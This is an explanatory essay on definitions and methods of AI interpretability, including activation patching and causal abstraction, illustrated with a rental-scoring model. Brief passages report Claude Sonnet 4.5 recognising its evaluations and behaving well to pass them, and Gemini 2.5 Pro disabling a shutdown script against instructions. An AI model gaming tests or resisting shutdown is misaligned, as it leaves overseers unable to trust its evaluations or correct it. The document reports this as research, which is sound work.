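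A developer who knows little about medicine may use a detailed account of how a model works to find faults, while a doctor with no training in machine learning may find the same account confusing. Broniatowski concludes that no single measure of interpretability can apply to everyone, although researchers might define one for the skills and traits they expect in a particular audience. Such a measure goes further than sorting people by role, since two applicants in the same position may differ greatly in how well they handle numbers. However, most of his evidence comes from research on how people read texts and judge numerical risks, and he calls the data that directly support his distinction between interpretation and explanation preliminary.

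### Research judged by what it makes possible

Research can also be judged by its usefulness. In *EIS II*, part of a series on interpretability for engineers, Casper (2023) drafted a very broad definition, under which an interpretability tool is any method that helps people predict or describe something new about a system. He then stopped caring about definitions, because he thought engineers should treat such tools as interchangeable with every other way of testing or repairing a model. In his view, finding that a model handles 85% of the data correctly is the same type of thing as a detailed account of its internal parts. This is good advice for choosing tools, but the definition is too broad, because the letting agency could satisfy it by publishing an accuracy figure that gave the applicant no information about the refusal.

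Casper's main illustration starts from a real failure in 2015, when users found that a Google image-recognition service often labelled Black people as gorillas. In his parable, an expert called Alice identifies the parts of the network that seem responsible. Another researcher edits the network accordingly, and it begins to label gorillas as people. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contain very few Black people. Adding more and retraining the model mostly solves the problem. The parable is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence about which approach usually works. A reader commented that Google's actual remedy, at least as of 2018, was to stop the service from labelling anything as a gorilla.

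Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team said that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It would work directly on problems that matter for the safety of future AI, and measure its progress with proxy tasks. A proxy task is an objective test on a present-day model that indicates progress towards a goal the team can't yet test directly. The team said it changed course partly because attempts at full reverse-engineering had made disappointing progress, and most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that reason at length and act over many steps. Another reason was that models had begun to show behaviour worth investigating, such as recognising when someone is testing them.

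Nanda said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that case studies had strongly influenced his thinking. One of his team's examples concerns Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's existing tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what a model's developers intend, unexpectedly found none. The model had become better at recognising the tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted this direction, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Google DeepMind notes that the direction might itself have contained something that encouraged misbehaviour, but doubts this.

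The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features, in the hope that people can understand each feature. It judged them by how accurately they reconstructed the original activity while using few features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the remaining error had to be before the features were useful. Practical tests were more informative. The team had expected classifiers built on these features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The features did help researchers discover things they hadn't thought to look for, such as internal signals of whether a model knows any facts about a given person or place.

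Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, turned this general attitude into criteria. They call interpretability research actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions towards goals outside interpretability. An action is a decision that people would not have taken without the insight. Research is more actionable the more precisely the researchers specify the action (concreteness) and the better they have tested whether it works (validation). The claim "This could inform safety research" scores low on both, while a tested method for correcting a particular fact inside a model scores high on both.

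Their criteria depend on the type of action. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the rental case.

| Type of action | Criterion | Test | In the rental case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a model's outputs | Comparative utility | Does the method beat ordinary alternatives, such as rewording the prompt or further training? | Does editing Model B's rule work better than fitting a new model to better records? |
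| | Mechanistic faithfulness | Does altering the identified part have the predicted effect? | Does raising Model A's income weight to 0.75 lift the applicant's score to 4.25? |
| | Generalisation | Does the finding hold for other inputs, training runs and models? | Does a fault found in one branch's model appear in another's? |
| | Specificity | Does the finding beat rival accounts, and does acting on it leave other behaviour alone? | Does correcting one unfair rule leave sound decisions unchanged? |
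| Using a model | Task enhancement | Do people perform their task better with the explanation? | Do officers catch more wrongful refusals? |
| | Understandability | Can the intended audience follow it? | Can the applicant follow the letter of refusal? |
| | Reliability | Does the explanation stay stable when the case barely changes? | Does the applicant get the same reason twice? |
| Shaping policy and future practice | Feasible governance | Does it make oversight cheaper or more practical than blunt measures? | Can an ombudsman check the model without suspending it? |

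The requirement to beat ordinary alternatives is probably the most important, because researchers often compare interpretability methods only with one another. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark in which prompting and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. They also report that, for 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer flagged the paper as not actionable enough.

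The table lists faithfulness only for actions that change a model's outputs. An explanation for users could therefore meet all three criteria for using a model and still misdescribe it. This could happen if Model A's formula were offered as an explanation of Model B. The formula is stable and easy to follow, and it might help officers notice refusals that income and rental history don't justify, but applicants would get the wrong reason for the decision. Anyone who applies the three criteria to explanations for the public should add faithfulness to them.

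### Better results without understanding

Suppose the agency lowers Model A's threshold from 4 to 3.5 and complaints fall. The agency has improved a measurable result, but no one understands the model any better. Critics of the pragmatic approach think much interpretability research could end up like this. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay replying to Google DeepMind, argues that researchers who study a model's insides take on extra work and then have to compete with simpler methods that skip it. On this view, the projects that survive will be those that improve the measurement, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. The essay advises researchers to choose one aim, either understanding the model or improving the measurement.

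Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, gives a practical reason to care about the difference. People sometimes repair software by changing settings until it works, without knowing why the repair worked, so they can't tell when it will stop working. If the agency doesn't know why complaints fell, it can't predict whether the lower threshold will still help after rents rise. In Gao's personal opinion, this matters especially for safety because future systems will probably differ greatly from current ones.

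One commenter on Gao's essay answered that people can't fully understand a large model, because it contains more detail than one person can hold in mind, and being certain of any answer about it would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates that answer. This is a good objection to seeking complete understanding but a weaker defence of doing without understanding, since people may still learn from a partial account why a repair works.

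The better reply is that a proxy task can test understanding directly. Google DeepMind describes an experiment in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. A simpler test is to state a hypothesis about a model, use it to predict the effect of a change, and make the change. In the rental case, someone who claims that Model B ignores income should predict that doubling the applicant's income will not change the refusal. If the hypothesis is wrong, the prediction will probably fail.

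This reply works only if people can't pass the task some other way. Google DeepMind admits that the hidden-goal experiment was imperfect in this respect, because the researchers had access to a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, and some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. The team also warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only models that openly write that they are about to lie. It doesn't count the work on Sonnet 4.5 as interpretability, even though that work used the model's internals, because its purpose was to control the model and the researchers understood very little of what was happening inside it. A good result on a task is evidence that a method is useful, but it is evidence of understanding only if people who misunderstood the model would have failed.

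Researchers also disagree about when to bring in such tasks. Google DeepMind recommends exploring freely for a limited period, often two weeks, and then looking for a task that can confirm the findings. Anthropic researchers found the Sonnet 4.5 result by wondering what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. Their team leader, Jack Lindsey, values objective tasks mainly as a final check. Orgad and colleagues likewise accept that curiosity-driven work has value even when nobody can predict what it will make possible.

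### Better decisions or only more confidence?

Asking people whether they like an explanation is a poor test of its value if that value lies in what they do with it. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations that language models had written about forecasts helped people make better judgments. In an earlier study, such explanations had scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence.

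A model forecast a French household's weekly electricity use from the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each feature, supplied the raw explanation. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turned these contributions into short narratives for 60 test weeks. The researchers then compared 2,730 judgments made with and without the narratives. The same two language models made these judgments, standing in for human readers.

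In all the comparisons below except the learning task, the judges had the raw SHAP numbers and the model's overall accuracy. They rated their own confidence from 1 to 5.

| Task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative | Confidence without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error was | 41.7% | 39.2% | 3.81 / 3.92 |
| Same task, repeated to include a mismatched narrative | 45.0% | 47.9% | 3.81 / 3.95 |
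| Predict how the forecast would move if an input changed | 53.3% | 57.9% | 3.97 / 4.00 |
| Estimate the error after studying five worked examples | 36.4% | 40.5% | 3.57 / 3.57 |
| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% | 3.98 / 3.99 |
| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% | 3.82 / 3.89 |

None of the accuracy differences in the first four rows was large enough to rule out chance. The figures in the first two rows are noisy enough that judges with the same information and no narrative scored 41.7% in one experiment and 45.0% in the other, a larger gap than the narratives produced in either. The study therefore found no benefit but can't rule one out. In the learning task, where the narratives appeared only in the worked examples, the estimated effect ranged from slight harm to substantial improvement.

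The last row shows the clearest result. The researchers altered the records of past consumption so that winter weeks looked unusually low and summer weeks unusually high, then ran the forecasting model again. Its forecasts no longer reflected the household's real consumption. The narratives faithfully described how the model had used the false figures, and made the results sound sensible. Judges who read them recognised half as many of the unreliable forecasts. They also did slightly better on the reliable ones, which suggests that the narratives made them more willing to call any forecast reliable.

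Lukassen and colleagues conclude that narratives raise confidence regardless of their content, but their evidence for this is weaker. In the experiment with mismatched narratives, the judges were clearly more confident after reading the right narrative than after reading none. Confidence also rose when the narrative described a different week, but this increase narrowly missed statistical significance. In the other experiments, adding a narrative did not clearly raise confidence. Overall, the study found no improvement in decisions and a small, inconsistent increase in confidence.

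Human readers might react differently, as might newer language models. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that fluent writing would mislead people even more, but they didn't test this. Earlier research with people gives some grounds for concern. In a 2021 study they cite, explanations led people to accept more of an AI system's wrong recommendations and did not improve the joint performance of person and system. In an experiment Broniatowski mentions, models with only a few features did not help people predict more accurately, and may have made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes because people had too much information to take in. Orgad and colleagues, citing work from 2025, also say that explanations do not reliably improve performance.

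These findings are a problem for any definition that counts trust as a benefit, as Shah's trust-inducing kind of explainability might seem to, because trust helps people only when the system is trustworthy. A fair test of an explanation should therefore include cases where the system is wrong and count how often people notice.

### Can other methods reach the same goals?

If interpretability is valuable only for what it makes possible, another method might achieve the same things. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues this in an article that Casper quotes with approval. She thinks that a focus on interpretability "artificially constrains the solution space", because it presents one possible solution as if it were the problem. Pedeferri's (2021) summary, also titled *Against Interpretability*, reports two further complaints, that the term is unclear and that a causal account of an output doesn't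 justify it, just as people don't give their reasons for an answer by describing their neurons. Model A's formula, for example, shows that the applicant fell half a point short, but not that 4 is a reasonable threshold. Krishnan recommends naming the real goals, such as fairness or reliability, and staying open about how to reach them. Pedeferri notes that she does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

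Her argument works well when people can name the goal and measure it. Grote takes a similar view of medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*. He considers opacity a problem if it threatens either of two goals: a model should work for patients beyond those it learned from, and doctors should make good decisions with its help. A hospital can check both without looking inside the model, by trying it on patients from elsewhere and comparing doctors' decisions with and without it. But such tests can put patients at risk, as a trial of the pneumonia model would have done.

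An investigation by Google DeepMind gives Krishnan partial support. While solving a series of math problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. This might have been a sign of self-preservation. The researchers read the reasoning the model wrote before acting and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, it always complied. The researchers still had to find out why the model behaved as it did, so the case shows only that people can sometimes do this without examining the network's internal activity.

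With Sonnet 4.5, ordinary testing had failed because the model recognised the tests. Google DeepMind's team could think of no method it expected to work better than altering the model's internal activity. Here people did need access to the internals, but little understanding of them.

Krishnan's advice is hardest to follow when people don't know what they are looking for, the problem Doshi-Velez and Kim called incompleteness. If people could list every goal and test for each one, they would have much less need to understand the model. Nobody at the hospital had thought to test whether the pneumonia model gave asthma patients a lower risk, and the researchers realized that it shouldn't only when they found that it did.

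Her argument also doesn't apply when the goal is for someone to know the reasons for a decision. Pedeferri defends explainability partly because people have a right to know how others assess them. The letting agency could check its model's accuracy against past tenancies and its fairness by auditing refusals, but the applicant still wouldn't know why the agency had refused them. Staff could run the model on different incomes and find that an income of 4,000 would be enough, without reading the formula. If they then told the applicant this, they would be giving an explanation.

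## Is a system interpretable when the causes of its outputs can be identified?

When the agency tells the applicant that an income of 4,000 would have been enough, it identifies a cause of the refusal. One of the most quoted definitions of interpretability is "the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision", where a decision means any output of an AI system, such as a category or a choice of action.

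### Who wrote the definition?

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the computer scientist Tim Miller credited this definition to a survey by Biran and Cotton (2017), *Explanation and justification in machine learning*, though other authors usually credit Miller himself. He wrote "observer" where most people now write "human". The review *Explain To Decide* (2023) quotes the survey as calling systems interpretable if "their operations can be understood by a human", which doesn't mention causes. The review adds that Miller adapted the survey's definition, so the word "cause" is probably his.

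Later authors seem to have replaced "observer" with "human". *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) keeps "observer", while *Machine Learning Interpretability* (2018) and the textbook chapter *Interpretability* have "human". All three name Miller but not Biran and Cotton. Miller may have encouraged the change, because his introduction also describes interpretability more loosely as how well a human could understand a system's decisions in context.

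The wording of a definition affects which systems count as interpretable. Staff who find the figure of 4,000 by trying different incomes have understood a cause of one refusal, which partly meets Miller's definition, but they have learned very little about the model's operations. An "observer" could also be a program that checks other programs, which the word "human" excludes.

Miller deliberately focused on single decisions. He studied everyday explanations of why a particular event happened and mostly set aside general scientific relationships. He treated "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms, and regarded explanation as only one way to help an observer understand a system's decisions. Another is to design the system so that its decisions are easier to understand. He distinguished interpretability and explanation from justification, which argues that a decision is good but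 may not describe how the system reached it.

### What can count as the cause?

Miller imagines a system that identifies arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders, from pictures. A user asks why it labelled one picture a spider rather than a beetle, and the system answers that the animal has eight legs. When the user asks how it determined this, it highlights the legs it counted. It associates eight legs with spiders because almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data had that label. It didn't label the animal an octopus because it only classifies arthropods.

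These answers give four different causes of the label: an input feature, an internal step, the training data and a design choice. The applicant's rejection also has several causes, including the history and income on the form and Model A's weights and threshold. If the agency fitted them to its records, the behaviour of past tenants is also a cause.

An explanation can also include a fact about the world that the model never receives. Suppose a large employer in the applicant's postcode closed, and many tenants there fell behind with their rent. The closure would explain why the postcode predicts missed rent, and perhaps why Model B uses it. But Model B has no information about anyone's job, so it would also refuse an applicant from that postcode who had kept their job. Similarly, the feature in the pneumonia study was asthma, but the patients survived because of the care they received.

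An explanation also needs a limit on which causes it includes. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) proposes that the causes of a prediction include everything needed to determine it and nothing superfluous. A computer performs many operations to produce an output, but a few equations determine all of them, so a person who understands the equations can ignore the individual operations. For Model A, the causes are the formula and the applicant's data.

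How much to include also depends on whether someone is asking about one output or all of them. The weight of −3 on missed payments made no difference to this applicant, who had none. But an auditor checking whether Model A was reliable would have to include that weight, because they would need to consider every output the model could produce.

### Finding causes by changing things

The philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation suits models well because people can run them again with different inputs. On this account, X causes Y if some intervention on X changes Y. An intervention sets X to a chosen value without affecting Y by any other route. For example, suppose Model B refuses someone who then takes a better-paid job in another town and is accepted after reapplying. The applicant's income and postcode have both changed. An experimenter who changed only the income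 on the form would find that it had no effect.

The table applies the test to Model A. The second applicant has no rental history, one missed payment and the same income of 3,000.

| Applicant | Change | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = 1, M = 0, I = 3 | None | 3.5 | Refuse |
| | One more year of history | 5.5 | Approve |
| | Another 1,000 of income | 4.0 | Approve |
| H = 0, M = 1, I = 3 | None | −1.5 | Refuse |
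| | Missed payment cleared | 1.5 | Refuse |
| | History of two years and nine months | 4.0 | Approve |

The first applicant's refusal has no single cause, since changing either history or income would reverse it. Miller states the interventionist view more strictly, saying that C causes E if and only if any change to E can be brought about solely by intervening on C. Taken literally, this would mean that neither feature caused the refusal, because changing the other one alone would also reverse it. The definition is better if it requires only that some intervention on C would change E.

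Miller recommends Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's formal definition of an actual cause, which he summarises in three conditions: the cause and the event both occurred, the event would not have occurred if the cause had taken some other value, and the cause contains nothing irrelevant. For the first applicant, "one year of history" and "an income of 3,000" each meet all three conditions.

The second applicant's case is harder. The missed payment took three points off the score, but clearing it would leave the score at 1.5, well below the threshold. So by Miller's summary, the missed payment was not a cause of the refusal. Treating it and the lack of history as a joint cause doesn't change this, because a longer history could reverse the refusal on its own, which makes the missed payment irrelevant.

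That seems wrong for something that counted so heavily against the applicant. One remedy is to explain the score rather than the decision, since removing the missed payment changes the score. Another is to test the effect of the missed payment with other facts about the applicant changed. If the applicant had two years of history, the score would be 2.5 with the missed payment and 5.5 without it, so the missed payment would decide the outcome.

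A similar problem arises outside computing. In one of Miller's examples, a man presses the remote control of a car that his wife has already unlocked with the key. Her key caused the car to unlock, even though the remote would have unlocked it if she hadn't. So a factor can be a cause even if the outcome would have been the same without it.

A refusal letter that lists the missed payment as a reason would be accurate about the score, but an applicant who cleared the debt because of the letter would be refused again. The letter should also say whether removing a factor would change the decision.

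### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts causal reasoning into three levels. Association concerns which things tend to occur together, and intervention concerns what happens when someone changes one of them. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

Suppose a researcher has only a summary of the agency's past decisions, in which refusals are more common among people with low incomes and people from certain postcodes. These associations don't show which feature the model uses. If the researcher can run the model, they can change the postcode alone and see that Model A's output never changes, which shows that the model doesn't use postcode. The counterfactual question is whether this applicant would have been approved with an income of 4,000.

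Staff can answer both the interventional and the counterfactual question about Model A with one calculation, because the formula is fixed and they know all three inputs. This is harder with a chatbot that picks its words partly at random, because if its answer changes after someone edits the question, the edit may not be the reason. Counterfactuals about people are harder still, because nobody can repeat a tenancy to find out whether a tenant who missed the rent would have paid it on a higher income.

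Miller connects the levels to the questions people ask, matching "what" questions with association and "how" questions with intervention. He thinks "why" questions are the most demanding because they require counterfactual reasoning. There is some evidence that people reason counterfactually. In an experiment he describes, participants watched two balls collide and judged whether the collision had caused one of them to go through a gate or miss it. Eye tracking showed them following the path the ball would have taken without the collision.

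According to *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020), Pearl claims that explanation requires a causal model of the environment and that associations are not enough. He is right about associations, but the agency can explain Model A's refusal without a causal model of the environment, because its staff can change the inputs and see whether the output changes.

The agency would need such a model to give good advice. Suppose it tells the applicant to earn another 1,000, and the applicant takes out a car loan to commute to a better-paid job, then misses a payment. The new score is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, lower than before. The statement that an income of 4,000 would have been enough was correct, but it assumed that nothing else changed.

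### Why this rather than that?

If a refusal has several causes, anyone explaining it has to choose among them. Miller argues that people do this by asking why P happened rather than Q, even when they don't mention Q. He calls P the fact and Q the foil, following the philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*).

In Miller's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the alternative was turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would have been a reason to do either.

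He also reports a classification by Van Bouwel and Weber, who distinguish contrasts between two properties of one thing, between two things, and between two times. The first applicant could ask about the same refusal in all these ways:

- **Why did the agency refuse me rather than approve me?** Either a longer history or a higher income would have been enough, so this contrast leaves two causes.
- **Why did it refuse me when it approved my friend?** The friend also earns 3,000 and has no missed payments, but has two years of history and scores 5.5. The difference is the rental history.
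- **Why did it refuse me now when it approved me six months ago?** At that time the applicant had half a year of history and an income of 6,000, which scored exactly 4. The difference is the fall in income. A short history can't be the answer, because it was even shorter then.

Each of the two comparisons with an approved application yields a single, different cause, and both answers are correct. An agency that always gave the same reason would sometimes fail to answer the applicant's question. It would do better to find out which comparison the applicant has in mind.

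Contrasts also make explanations shorter. In Miller's simplified table of arthropods, having six legs is enough to explain why an animal is a beetle rather than a spider. A complete explanation of why it is a beetle would also have to mention its eyes and wings, because bees and flies have six legs too.

Van Bouwel and Weber hold that some why-questions have no foil, meaning an alternative with which the fact is contrasted, though many philosophers think every why-question has one. In their view, some people only want to know how a fact came about, and answering them requires an unbroken chain of causes. For example, a regulator examining Model A might want every step of the calculation without having a particular alternative in mind.

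Miller's account of selection mainly describes how people choose causes, and he says that cognitive biases affect their choices, so it is a risky guide to what an agency should say. He suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to persuade someone to act in a positive way. Such an explanation would fail his own definition of interpretability, because the person would misidentify the cause. Selecting a cause to suit the question is reasonable only if the explanation includes nothing false.

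### Are neural networks already explainable?

Anyone can find the causes of Model A's outputs, but it is difficult to choose among them. Many authors doubt that people can find the causes of a large neural network's outputs. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), it is an open question what forms of explanation are possible.

Erasmus and colleagues argue that such networks are already explainable, using accounts of scientific explanation that philosophers have been developing since the 1940s. They apply four of these accounts to a network that assesses the density of breast tissue, a risk factor for cancer, in mammograms. The network has 18 layers and learned from 41,479 images. In tests, it agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time when sorting tissue into four categories.

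| Account | What an explanation does | Applied to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | Deduces the event from laws and particular facts | The weights and the image's values together imply the classification |
| Inductive-statistical | Shows that the event was probable, given statistical laws and facts | Details of the training and the images show why the outputs are probably accurate |
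| Causal-mechanical | Traces the processes and interactions that led to the event | Signals pass between units and combine until they reach the output |
| New mechanist | Describes the parts and activities that regularly produce the event | Units and layers process an image from input to classification |

The deductive explanation of Model A's refusal takes one line. The formula serves as the law, the applicant's data are the facts, and the refusal follows because 3.5 is less than 4. The network's explanation has the same form but is far longer.

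Erasmus and colleagues argue that an explanation is still an explanation however long it is. If someone replaces one law in a deduction with a hundred laws that together imply it, the conclusion still follows. Whether someone understands the explanation, however, depends partly on the person.

Interpretation, in their sense, replaces a difficult explanation with an easier one. The new explanation may be local, covering only some of the original cases. For applicants with one year of history and no missed payments, Model A's whole formula reduces to "income must be at least 4,000". It may also be isomorphic, keeping the structure but changing the form. Doubling every number in Model A gives

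4H − 6M + I ≥ 8,

which makes the same decisions without fractions. Or it may be an approximation, such as a surrogate. Decision trees can imitate networks as closely as anyone likes, but a close imitation of a useful network tends to be a very large tree, which may be no easier to understand.

Other authors relate explanation and interpretation differently. Tomsett and colleagues use "interpretation" to mean the understanding a person gains from an explanation, rather than a second explanation. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines interpreting a system as explaining what it is doing in terms that humans can understand, which makes explanation and interpretation a single step. It uses "explainability" for explanations aimed at ordinary people and "interpretability", in its narrower sense, for those aimed at theorists.

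Some philosophers object that an explanation has to suit its audience, so a list of weights that nobody can follow doesn't explain anything. Erasmus and colleagues answer that people must have an explanation before they can understand it, and that students often encounter explanations they don't yet understand. For a similar reason, they disagree with the part of Woodward's account that wants explanations to be deeper or more satisfying than older accounts require. They think these qualities make an explanation better but don't determine whether it is one.

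This is a consistent way to use the words, but it doesn't give people what they want when they call for explainable AI. Erasmus and colleagues make the same complaint about the view that explanations are physical things in the world, which they say would make every existing network explainable, but not in a relevant way. Their own position has much the same weakness, since a patient who asks about a mammogram doesn't want all the network's weights. The practical problem then becomes interpretation, and they accept that we must decide what makes explanations understandable before we can judge whether an interpretation has succeeded.

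Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example that suggests identifying a cause is not enough. Researchers found that CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet, classified an apple as a phone when they stuck a label reading "phone" on it. The label was a cause by Woodward's test, because adding it changed the classification. But identifying this cause doesn't explain why CLIP relied on the writing instead of the object.

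A complete list of CLIP's weights would satisfy the deductive account, but nobody could have seen from it why CLIP made its mistake. Researchers found a better explanation by studying the network's parts. Some of its units responded to both images and text, and knowing this made it easy to explain the mistake and to predict what CLIP would do with other labelled objects.

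## What would show that an internal mechanism caused a behaviour?

To show that a mechanism inside a network caused its behaviour, researchers have to intervene on the mechanism and rule out other mechanisms that could have produced the same results. Finding units that respond to something, as researchers did in CLIP, doesn't show that those units affect the output, because the rest of the network may not use them.

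### What counts as a mechanistic explanation?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out which computations give a network its abilities, and to use that knowledge in science and engineering, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). The paper divides the work into decomposing the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. For example, a researcher might pick out one unit, describe it as adding up an applicant's payment record, and then change its value to see whether the output changes as expected.

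*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation covers only the neural network, which is one part of a chatbot. The network only assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Other software chooses one and may add a search engine or extra instructions. Similarly, if the letting agency sent borderline applications to a manager, studying the network would not explain the manager's refusals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think researchers could study whole systems in the same way as models, and that the field focuses on models because of an accident of its history.

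An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. The preprint of *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example of someone who says that the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed a pen off a desk. This describes a chain of causes, but it isn't ontic because there is no aether. In neural networks, the features that researchers posit to make sense of the units' activity may not exist either. The preprint concedes that there may be no clear test of whether a feature is real, but argues that networks predict new cases so well that their success would be a miracle if nothing inside them corresponded to the world. This is a reason to think a successful network represents something real, but not that any particular researcher has described it correctly.

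A causal-mechanistic explanation names the parts of a system and traces, without gaps, how they produce the result. For example, a metal rod expands when heated because its atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average distance between them. The law that metals expand when heated is not an explanation in this sense. Neither is a correlation, or a statement of purpose such as "the heart exists to pump blood".

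An explanation is falsifiable if an experiment could show it is wrong. "Setting this unit to zero will lower the score by 2" is much easier to test than "This unit deals with risk."

None of these conditions guarantees that people can follow the explanation. A network might rely on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect its outputs but can't be understood by humans. They describe the hope that there are few or no important alien concepts as a central conjecture of the field, but they don't argue that it is true.

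They also want more than fidelity, or agreement on outputs, which they call behavioural faithfulness. An explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's at each layer. For example, two people can add the same three numbers, one starting with the first two and the other with the last two. They will get the same total but usually different intermediate sums.

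### Activation patching

Suppose the agency replaces Model A with a small neural network that calculates the same score. The network receives three numbers: history points a = 2H, a penalty b = −3M for missed payments, and income points c = 0.5I. It has two internal units,

u = a + b and v = c,

and its output is u + v. As before, the agency approves anyone who scores at least 4. An investigator can read and overwrite both units but doesn't know these formulas.

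An activation is the value that a unit takes on a particular input. In activation patching, the investigator copies an activation from one run of the network into another:

1. Run the network on the first applicant, for whom a = 2, b = 0 and c = 1.5. The units take the values u = 2 and v = 1.5, and the score is 3.5.
2. Run it on the friend with two years of history, for whom a = 4, b = 0 and c = 1.5. Now u = 4 and v = 1.5, and the score is 5.5.
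3. Run it on the first applicant again, but overwrite u with the friend's value of 4. The score becomes 4 + 1.5 = 5.5.
4. Divide the change by the original difference between the two scores: (5.5 − 3.5) / (5.5 − 3.5) = 1.

Copying v instead changes nothing, so its result is 0. The whole difference between the two applicants therefore passes through u. With a language model, researchers might use two prompts that differ only in the name of a city. They copy the activity at one layer for one word from one run into the other, measure how much the probability of the answer changes, and repeat this for other layers and words.

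Patching is an intervention in Woodward's sense, applied inside the model. It shows that u made a difference, but not what u stands for. The two applicants differ only in their rental history, so patching would have given the same result if u had held only the history points and v had held both the income points and the penalty.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt the philosopher Harding's three conditions for saying that a network's activity represents a property. The activity must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible to make the activity misrepresent the property. Copying the friend's value into u is relevant to the last two conditions because it made the network score an applicant with one year of history as if they had two.

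The result can also depend on which run the investigator starts from. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a tiny network whose input is 0 or 1. Units A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If the investigator starts with an input of 1 and overwrites A with 0, the output stays at 1 because of B, so A seems not to matter. If the investigator starts with an input of 0 and overwrites A with 1, the output changes to 1, so A seems to fully control it. Large networks have similar backups. When researchers remove a component that seemed important, the output sometimes hardly changes because other components compensate. Researchers call this the hydra effect.

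### Causal abstraction

To find out what u stands for, the investigator needs a hypothesis about the steps of the calculation. A simple causal model, such as a short algorithm, is a causal abstraction of a network if changing matching parts of each gives matching results. The investigator therefore has to propose both an algorithm and a mapping from each of its variables to a part of the network.

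Two algorithms for the rental score are:

- **The history account:** first calculate P = a + b, then add c. The mapping places P in unit u.
- **The income account:** first calculate Q = b + c, then add a. The mapping places Q in unit v.

Both always give the right score, so ordinary inputs can't distinguish them. An interchange intervention can. The investigator chooses a base input x and a source input x′, and runs the network on x with the unit's value from x′. The investigator then does the same to the algorithm, running it on x with the variable's value from x′, and compares the outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), a measure from work by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, is the share of pairs on which they agree. If f is the network and g is the algorithm, the IIA of the history account over n pairs is

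IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[ f(x; u ← u(x′)) = g(x; P ← P(x′)) ].

The arrow means "overwrite with", and 1[…] is 1 when the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise.

The table uses the first applicant's current application (2, 0, 1.5), their application from six months ago (1, 0, 3), and the second applicant's (0, −3, 1.5).

| Base | Source | History account: network / algorithm | Income account: network / algorithm |
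|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Six months ago | 2.5 / 2.5 | 5 / 5 |
| Six months ago | Current | 5 / 5 | 2.5 / 2.5 |
| Current | Second applicant | −1.5 / −1.5 | 3.5 / 0.5 |
| Second applicant | Current | 3.5 / 3.5 | −1.5 / 1.5 |
| Six months ago | Second applicant | 0 / 0 | 2.5 / −0.5 |
| Second applicant | Six months ago | 2.5 / 2.5 | 0 / 3 |

The history account matches the network on all six pairs, so its IIA is 1. The income account matches it on two, so its IIA is about 0.33. The income account fails because v doesn't contain the penalty.

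An investigator could easily have missed this. The income account agrees with the network whenever both applicants have the same number of missed payments, so its IIA would also be 1 on a test set of people with perfect payment records. Its IIA would be 1 even on these six pairs if the investigator compared decisions instead of scores, because the network and the algorithm fall on the same side of the threshold for all six. A perfect IIA is therefore weak evidence for an account unless the inputs and the measure of agreement could have given rival accounts a lower IIA.

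### One network, many mechanisms

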